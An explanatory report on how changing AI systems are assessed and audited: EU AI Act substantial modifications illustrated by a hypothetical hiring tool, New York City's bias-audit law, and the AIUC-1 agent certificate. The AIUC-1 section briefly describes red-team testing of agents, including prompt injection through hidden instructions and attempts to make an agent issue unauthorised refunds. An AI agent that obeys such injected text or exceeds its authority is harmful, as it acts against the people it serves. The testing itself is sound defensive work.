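Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new conformity assessment. The same paragraph exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them.

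Changes of purpose are usually easier to judge. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a program for ranking job applicants. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider, with the provider's duties, because it made the change. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the program from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, because the new use falls under the same entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses.

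The other effect is harder to judge, because the Act doesn't explain when a change "affects" compliance. The word probably covers changes after which the old evidence no longer shows that the system complies. If it covered only changes that made the system non-compliant, a new assessment would serve little purpose, since the system would fail it. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, supports the broader reading because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

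The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, defines a substantial change more narrowly than the recital does. In Schnurr's summary, a change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not cover it, it adds a danger or worsens an existing one, and the product then needs new safeguards. An update that made Sifter more accurate for every group of applicants would probably not be substantial under the Blue Guide, but it might be under the recital. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

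### Four changes to Sifter

The March edit might be one line asking the model to give its reasons in shorter sentences, or one line telling it to prefer applicants without gaps in their employment. The second could push down people who had been ill or had looked after children, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Schnurr's list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes new system prompts that unlock capabilities, and changes to safety filters and human oversight. Even the request for shorter sentences might shift some scores, because language models are sensitive to wording, and the maker has to rerun its tests to find out. A customer can cause a similar shift without any edit, by lowering the shortlist's cut-off in the settings.

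The June fine-tuning is not a substantial modification if the January documents described it and the results stay within the limits set there. If the documents didn't mention it, whether it counts as one depends on the results. Schnurr treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as an ambiguous case, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The exemption in Article 43(4) arguably doesn't cover Sifter, because it is for systems that continue to learn and Sifter learns only when its maker trains it. This probably matters little, since Article 3(23) excludes planned changes anyway.

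The supplier's update in September raises a different problem, because the definition covers any "change to an AI system" without specifying who makes it. Sifter could apparently undergo a substantial modification without its maker's knowledge. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A literal reading could therefore make the supplier responsible for a hiring program it doesn't know exists, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended. Punzi and colleagues place the responsibility on the company that builds the high-risk product, but note that this company depends on the supplier for the technical information it needs to prove compliance.

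Schnurr gives a hospital example of the same difficulty. One company's program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another company's program uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first company recalibrates its program under a plan it declared in advance, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarms may then work less well, even though nobody has changed them.

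*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Sifter isn't an agent, but its maker is in a similar position if it can't tell when the model has changed. The maker could insist on a contract for a fixed version of the model. It could also run the same few hundred CVs through Sifter every night and look for a jump in the scores, which would probably reveal a large change by the next morning.

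If the maker had not planned the December replacement, it is the clearest case, because all the January test results came from a different model. It also resembles the recital's example of a new software architecture. If the January documents did allow for a new model, the question is whether a provider can plan for a model it has never tested.

| Change | Where the answer is fairly clear | Where it is disputed |
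|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Not substantial if tests show no meaningful change in the rankings | Rankings shift, but accuracy stays at the stated level |
| Fine-tuning | Not substantial if planned, documented and within the limits | Unplanned retraining on the same kind of data |
| Silent supplier update | Substantial if unplanned and Sifter no longer meets a requirement | Who is responsible, and whether "the supplier may update the model" counts as a plan |
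| New model | Substantial if unplanned and accuracy or bias changes significantly | The plan allowed for a new model only in general terms |

According to the Blue Guide, manufacturers reassessing a modified product don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This works well for a kettle with a new plug, but it is hard to name any part of Sifter's output that a new language model would leave unaffected. Sifter's maker, which wants to release the update, also decides whether it is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment.

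### Changes planned in advance

Planned changes are exempt from reassessment, so the more broadly a provider writes its plan, the more changes are exempt. Schnurr calls the plan's breadth a strategic choice because it determines who will later bear the burden of reassessment. A plan that permitted "improvements to the model" would exempt nearly every change to Sifter in 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. When it authorises a device, it can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new marketing submission. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an early version of these plans, which covered the changes the manufacturer expected to make and the methods it would use to keep the device safe and effective while making them. Plans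 now contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The protocol includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer sets before the new version exists. For example, the maker of a stroke-detection program could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release only versions that find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed test. The maker could not use the plan to turn the program into a tumour detector, because the device must keep its intended use.

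Sifter's maker could write such a plan for its fine-tuning. The plan might allow one run a quarter, on applications for the same kinds of jobs, and permit release only if agreement with the panel is at least 88 per cent and no group's chance of being shortlisted falls by more than two percentage points. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas no outsider has to approve Sifter's, although an authority can ask for the documents later.

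A plan could also permit any new model that passes certain tests. This would cover the switch in December without anyone predicting which model the company would choose. But the maker wrote its tests with the January model in mind, and a new model may have weaknesses the old one lacked. For instance, if the January model never invented qualifications for an applicant, the tests may not check for this.

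Little of what manufacturers have learned from using these plans is public. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that a manufacturer not release a modification that fails its criteria, and that it record the failure. That record stays with the manufacturer, so outsiders can't easily find out how often planned updates fail, or how often a bad one meets the criteria.

### One recipe, 59 results

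Outside medicine, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) measured how often fine-tuning fails when someone repeats it. Every run involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, so the same procedure produces a somewhat different model each time. Choi and colleagues call everything except the random draw the "recipe": the base model, the data, the procedure, the software and the rule for what may vary at random.

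The experiment covered 36 recipes, each pairing one of nine language models with one of four amounts of training data. Each recipe was run 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. The models had to recognise whether an answer to a question was invented. A run counted as a failure if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on invented and on genuine answers, was below 70 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

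In one recipe, most runs scored about 97 per cent, but 12 of the 59 fell below 70 per cent, and several were close to guessing. The mean was 88.4 per cent, though almost no run produced that score. Of the 27 recipes with a mean of at least 70 per cent, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Reliability on one kind of data also did not guarantee reliability on another. A recipe based on the model BERT-base never failed in 59 runs, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogues.

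Under one proposal, whoever trains a model would publish a recipe card giving the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the probability of failure. If none of *N* runs fails, the bound at 90 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.1^(1/*N*), which is about 37 per cent after five runs and 3.8 per cent after 59. To show at that confidence that a recipe fails at most once in ten runs, a company needs at least 22 runs without a failure. One recipe failed in 3 of 59 runs, or 5 per cent, but its upper bound was 11 per cent, so even 59 runs were not enough to show this. Choi and colleagues looked for failure rates in the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models and found none.

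Sifter's maker can test each new version and discard the bad ones, and Choi and colleagues agree that recipe cards don't replace this check. A card would show whether the quarterly plan is realistic. If Sifter's recipe failed as often as the one with 12 failures in 59 runs, the probability of at least one failure in the year's four runs would be 1 − (47/59)⁴, or about 60 per cent. After a failed run, a company that has promised its customers an update might be tempted to lower its pass mark.

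The experiments used fairly small models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, so the failure rates may not carry over to the model Sifter's maker rents. Even for the largest, 59 runs took only about 2.6 hours, but fine-tuning a much larger model 59 times could be expensive. The company that trains the model also fills in the card, and no outsider can confirm that it counted every run.

### Is it still the same system?

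Recital 128 states that a substantially modified system should count as a new AI system. This assumes that someone can tell when a changed system is still the same one, a problem philosophers know as the ship of Theseus. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) identifies an AI system by its function, by the commitments that define proper functioning in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness, and by how well it currently meets those commitments, rather than by its parts. On this account, a changed system is still the same system if all three stay the same.

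By this criterion, Sifter could still be the same product in December with an entirely different model, but the line about employment gaps could have made it a new product in March if it made the results less fair. The criterion is closer to what buyers care about than a count of replaced parts, but it makes whether Sifter is the same product depend on what somebody has measured. If the panel's test CVs included nobody who had trained abroad, two models could have identical scores and still treat such applicants differently, so the new parts would still be a good reason to re-examine the system.

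Applied strictly, the criterion would also make Sifter a new product after every half-point gain in accuracy. Ferrario avoids this by combining the measurements into a few broad levels, so that only a move from one level to another requires a new assessment. The provider would choose the weights but would have to declare and justify them. A temporary decline on one measure might be acceptable if the others stayed high. This is risky for hiring software because a gain in overall accuracy could offset a loss among older applicants, so a separate minimum for each group would be safer.

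According to Ferrario, the Act also has no criterion for when two copies of a system like Sifter, in use at the same time, count as the same system. One shop might still have the January version while another has the December version, both with the same name and CE mark. If the first shop discovers that its copy marks down foreign diplomas, the maker or an authority must decide whether the finding applies to the second shop's copy. With a version number next to the mark, the shops could at least see that they have different versions.

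### Updates that users cannot see

A legally minor update can still mislead people who have learned to work with the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Recruiters who use Sifter may have noticed over several months that it undervalues people who have worked in restaurants, and they may correct for this. If the June version no longer undervalues these people, recruiters who keep making the correction will overvalue them.

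Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a program that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After a change to the hospital's scanners, the provider retrains the program. Its overall performance improves slightly and stays within the limits of its assessment, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the program stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

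Telling users about every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider compares the system's current measurements with those from the day it went into use, and informs users if the total difference exceeds the threshold. Suppose Sifter's maker tracks agreement with the panel and the shortlisting rates for all applicants and for those from restaurants. At launch in January, the figures are 90, 20 and 12 per cent. After the June update, they are 91, 21 and 18 per cent. The differences add up to 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 percentage points, so with a threshold of 5, recruiters would see an on-screen notice. Comparing each version with January's, rather than with the previous one, also prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed.

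The rule works only if the maker tracks the right things. If it had left out restaurant workers, the total would have been 2 points and the recruiters would have seen nothing. Averages can hide much more. Two versions that each make the right yes-or-no decision on 900 of 1,000 CVs can still disagree on as many as 200. The maker could count these disagreements by running both versions on the same CVs.

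A notice also does little for the people Sifter rejects. They don't see the recruiter's screen, and they usually apply only once, so they have no earlier result to compare with. If an update makes the results unfair to a group, the maker has to correct the problem, not just tell the recruiters.

### A claim with an expiry date

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes replacing the fixed certificate with a narrower claim that a specific configuration, used for a specific mix of tasks, fails less often than a stated rate. The claim has a stated confidence level and expiry date. The configuration includes the model version, the prompt and the connected tools. If any part of the configuration changes, monitoring raises an alarm or the claim expires, the company would have to withdraw the claim and use a fallback. In Sifter's case, recruiters would read the CVs themselves.

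For Sifter, a failure could mean that it rejects an applicant whom a panel of recruiters considers clearly suitable, or shortlists one who is clearly unsuitable. Most of deVadoss's simulations use a maximum failure rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 400 and a 2.5 per cent risk of passing a system that should fail. With these figures, an independent auditor would secretly choose 400 real applications at random and give them to the panel afterwards, and Sifter would pass with at most 11 failures. At five minutes per CV, one recruiter would need about 33 hours, which is practical for an audit once or twice a year.

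But Sifter changes more often than that. deVadoss counts every change to the configuration as a substantial modification. This settles most of the disputed cases above, but it treats a corrected comma the same as a new model. Sifter has two prompt edits a month, plus four fine-tuning runs and two changes of model a year, so it would need 30 audits a year. Those would take 12,000 applications and 1,000 hours of reading.

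Repeated audits also give a bad version more chances to pass by luck. This is why deVadoss introduces an error budget, a limit on the risk of false passes over a whole series of audits. The simulations compare three ways of spending it over 24 audits. In the harder scenario, where the unacceptable systems fail at exactly the 5 per cent limit, the results were:

| Rule | Acceptable systems that pass | Series with at least one false pass |
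|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted risk at every audit | 21% | 1% |
| Start afresh at every audit | 94% | 23% |
| Earn back part of the budget with each pass | 92% | 34% |

The halving rule is the strictest, but after the fifteenth audit even an acceptable system has almost no chance of passing. At 30 audits a year, Sifter would reach that point in six months. The earning rule allows some false passes but keeps them to a small share of all passes, about 3 per cent in this simulation. That may satisfy a regulator supervising thousands of products more than a shop that has bought one of them.

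The maker could also improve its chances of passing by declaring a favourable mix of tasks, such as mostly applications for shop jobs when customers also use Sifter to choose managers. deVadoss suggests a financial penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real one. In the simulations, a large enough penalty nearly eliminated the false passes gained this way. But someone independent would have to see what customers use Sifter for, and job applications are full of personal data.

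The silent update in September would cause more trouble. If the supplier keeps the same version name, the recorded configuration doesn't change and the claim still appears valid, so only monitoring can reveal the problem. In simulations where the failure rate rose from 2 to 8 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 tasks only 45 per cent of the time. When the rate rose to 20 per cent, the monitor always raised one, after 55 tasks on average. These simulations assume that someone finds out about each failure. Recruiters find out when Sifter shortlists an unsuitable person, but rarely when it rejects a suitable one.

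A system can also pass a check on its overall failure rate while failing a small group much more often. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants have foreign diplomas, and Sifter fails for 15 per cent of them but only 2 per cent of everyone else. By deVadoss's calculation, Sifter would pass an audit of 400 applications about 85 per cent of the time, and only about four of those applications would come from this group. A reliable check needs 312 from the group, which takes about 31,200 applications if the auditor draws at random. An auditor who can identify the group's members can select them directly. Foreign diplomas are easy to identify, but CVs often don't mention a disability or ethnic origin.

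All these figures come from simulations, and deVadoss didn't test the proposal on a real AI system. The expiry date is still a clear improvement for products like Sifter. deVadoss writes that the AI Act's conformity assessment has no expiry. This is true of declarations that providers sign themselves, but certificates from notified bodies have a limited term. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, already requires new tests every quarter.

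Sifter's maker could make the proposal workable by grouping its changes into one monthly release. The twelve audits would take about 400 hours of reading a year. Recruiters could fill in the missing information about failures by regularly reading a random sample of rejected CVs. The maker would also need a contract that forbids silent updates and keeps the old model available until the new version has passed. A shop would then know which version it was using and how long the stated failure rate was supposed to hold, but applicants with foreign diplomas would still require a separate test.

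## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The employer receives no certificate or seal. But the auditor must examine the software's outputs and count the candidates it selects, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can finish an audit without seeing any outputs.

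The duty falls on the employer, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. A Brooklyn shop that rents Sifter would have to arrange the audit, or rely on one that Sifter's maker arranged, and publish the results on its own website.

### Who audits, and with what data

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as one that can judge impartially and has not helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, the auditor may not have an employment relationship with, or a significant financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that uses the software. The employer or vendor still chooses the auditor. The definition requires no qualification, experience or accreditation.

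The auditor must normally use historical data, the records of how the software treated real candidates. Employers may pool their records, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or is new to the software. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

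Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's audit rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out particular periods if the report discloses the omission.

An employer must stop using the software once its latest audit is more than a year old. The timing rules don't mention updates, so an audit apparently stays valid for the full year even if Sifter gets a new model a week later.

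The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the software. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

### The impact ratio

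The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a chain of shops in New York used Sifter to decide whom to interview last year.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 114 | 38% | 0.76 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a complete audit contains 23 ratios. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

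American employers usually compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines on job discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether intentionally or not. The chain's ratio of 0.76 is below that threshold. If the chain had selected six more women, their selection rate would have been 40 per cent and the ratio exactly 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for enforcement, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a lower ratio can still defend its procedure by showing that it selects for something the job requires, and a higher ratio doesn't rule out discrimination. The rule may also matter less to federal agencies now, since Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo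 from June arguing against enforcement based on adverse impact.

Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no pass mark. The chain could publish its ratio of 0.76 and keep using Sifter, and so could a chain with a ratio of 0.3. The city's rules include a sample audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, giving the women a ratio of 0.33. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but Local Law 144 only requires the employer in that example to publish the table.

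So the auditor attests that someone did the calculation, not that the software is fair. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the published audits in *Auditing the Audits* and found that some auditors and vendors had added their own verdicts. One auditor declared that software had "passed" its standards, even where it didn't know the sex or race of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anything. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any biases, which impact ratios cannot show.

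### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio describes what software did to real people, and few certificates contain anything as concrete. But it only compares how often the software selected people from each group and doesn't show whether they were the right people. Software that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for any large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and got 6 out of 9 for her English. If the software inflates everyone's scores equally, an audit under Local Law 144 will not reveal the problem.

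The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, which leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. In 2023, a tutoring company settled a case in which the EEOC accused it of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such software could still have a perfect impact ratio for sex.

Using the median can also hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose Sifter scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit correctly reports a ratio of 1. If the shop has time to interview only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

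Pooled data can hide what happens at a single employer. Suppose a pool contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, including 100 of each from one employer. That employer selected 50 of its men and 20 of its women, a ratio of 0.4, while the others selected half of each sex. The pool's ratio is 0.99, and the employer may publish that figure as its audit. According to Gerchick and colleagues, readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its posted audit.

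Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the results. If the software selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In one of the city's sample tables, software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and there were 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the software rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the published 0.84.

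For very small groups, a single decision can change the result. In the same sample audit, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that, like this one, makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but they must still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate. The exemption is statistically reasonable, but it means the audits give the least information about some of the groups with the most reason to worry.

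Readers also have no ratio for human decisions to compare with the software's, because no law requires employers to publish one. A ratio of 0.76 might be worse than that of the managers who used to read the CVs, or much better.

### Why silence is impossible to interpret

The most extensive check on whether employers obeyed the law is *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, during the law's first months, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent directly to applicants. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample covers professional jobs better than shop work.

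Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so a missing audit or notice doesn't show that an employer broke it.

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Suppose two shops use the same hiring software, Sifter. One interviews everybody on Sifter's shortlist, so it needs an audit. The other tells its managers to give Sifter's score the same weight as work experience, so it doesn't need one. Neither applicants nor researchers can see this difference. The second shop's managers may in practice follow the score every time, but somebody would have to watch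 them work to find out.

An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no such software, use some but consider itself exempt, be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it is keeping secret. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but could not determine how many were required to. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and some were no doubt right.

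Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives potential claimants evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. They don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the software.

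One employer in the survey said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York to comply with the law. This change in conduct doesn't show that hiring there became fairer, since people can discriminate too. Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination without knowing which employers use the software.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and employers post audits wherever they like. Some employers overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same address. For 25 reports from 2023, the team found only 13 successors from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the software is in use.

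In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, whereas Wright and colleagues had counted only 9 such ratios among 386. These results are compatible because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one. The 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the software is biased, particularly as some of the groups are tiny. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection or scoring rate less than four-fifths that of a white group.

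The quality of the data is more worrying, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough detail to calculate bounds on the ratios, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random, so the results did not measure the hiring software. Other test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so none should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one that did.

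### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints but received few. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring software. Operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that operators told one caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

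The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The department had its own workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but had not used either. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

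Reviewing those 32 companies could hardly have shown how widespread non-compliance was, because the names came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing companies that had posted audits. An employer that used Sifter and published nothing would not have been on the list. A company that ignored the law could therefore avoid the scrutiny that a partly compliant one might receive.

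The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their software. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

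WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies in the city to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine also outlined an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws. These plans and resources make inspections more likely, but they are not evidence of how employers behave. The effect of any inspections will depend largely on whether they include companies that have published nothing.

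### The case for publishing

Nearly everything known about the faults of these audits comes from the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues learned that an auditor had used random scores because the report disclosed it, and they found selection rates that didn't match the applicant numbers in the same table. The Comptroller's staff was able to repeat the city's review and got a different answer. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement of applicability or the 43 criteria for Vienna's e-mail sorter in this way. Those assessments may be more careful than many of New York's, but the public has to take the certifier's word for it.

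Published figures also let readers apply their own standard. A union might object to any ratio below 0.9, while a statistician might ignore a low ratio based on 17 people. If the city only issued certificates with a pass mark of 0.8, neither could tell a ratio of 0.81 from one of 0.99. And if the city required all 23 ratios to reach 0.8, some fair software would fail by chance. Vendors would then have a reason to try different periods or pools of data until they found one that passed.

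This defence is much weaker for the applicants, whom the law was supposed to help. The trained students often failed to find an audit or notice within half an hour, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The people who have used the figures are researchers, lawyers and officials, and they can use only what employers choose to post.

Two proposed reforms would make it clearer what a missing audit means. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to all software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they use the software. If the city did both, a shop that used Sifter without an entry in the register would be breaking the law, and an inspector could show this by checking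 the shop's software bills against the register.

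## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents based on tests

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, relies on testers who try to make the agents misbehave, whereas New York's auditors study decisions that hiring software has already made. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as looking up an order, paying a refund or phoning a customer, so it can do damage before anyone reads its output.

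The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Each certificate covers one identified agent with its tools and settings. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, became AIUC's partner in October. Their joint offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used review of how service companies protect data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A month later, BlackLine announced that it was the first accounting software company to earn an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

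### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reprints the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1, which has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example | Requirements for outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another | 0 |
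| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to hijack the agent | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic outputs | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks | 0 |

These requirements contain 130 controls, or specific measures, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the certified company ElevenLabs. Half are mandatory and half are optional, and the agent's capabilities affect which ones apply. For example, an agent that writes software needs safeguards against insecure code.

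AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund shows how documents and tests fit together. The auditor checks the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or open restricted data. Human approval of each refund is an optional further safeguard. Some entire requirements are also optional, including monitoring the agent's risks in use and flagging high-risk outputs for human review. Letting users pause or redirect the agent is optional too, so an agent can apparently earn the certificate without that feature.

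Six requirements call for outside tests at least once a quarter. The testers look for harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's purpose, hallucinations (invented statements), misuse of tools, and any other risks the company has identified. They also try attacks such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read. The society domain does not require outside tests of the agent. The company can submit test results from the underlying model's developer, so the maker of an agent built on Claude could rely on Anthropic's own tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks and weapons.

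The document review is also more thorough than ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, reports that the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision introduced controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. In April, AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, as CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports. Frequent revision makes sense when attackers keep inventing new methods, but two agents certified in the same year may have met different requirements. A buyer comparing them needs to know which version the auditor used.

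### A voice agent from scoping to certificate

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and runs ElevenAgents, a platform on which other companies build agents that talk to their customers. It was the first voice AI company to earn the certificate. Limebear's account comes from a company that holds the certificate, uses it in marketing, and helps shape the standard's requirements for voice agents.

The process begins with a gap assessment, which establishes what the agents do and which policies, documents and safeguards already exist. A typical gap might be the lack of a plan for when an agent gives a customer harmful advice. The company then fills the gaps. Schellman, which also audited Anthropic and OpenAI under ISO/IEC 42001, explains in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that AIUC's own staff work with the client on both steps.

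Next, AIUC tests the production system, the version that customers use. ElevenLabs's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Finally, an auditor evaluates all the evidence. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC told the FSB that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* also says that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

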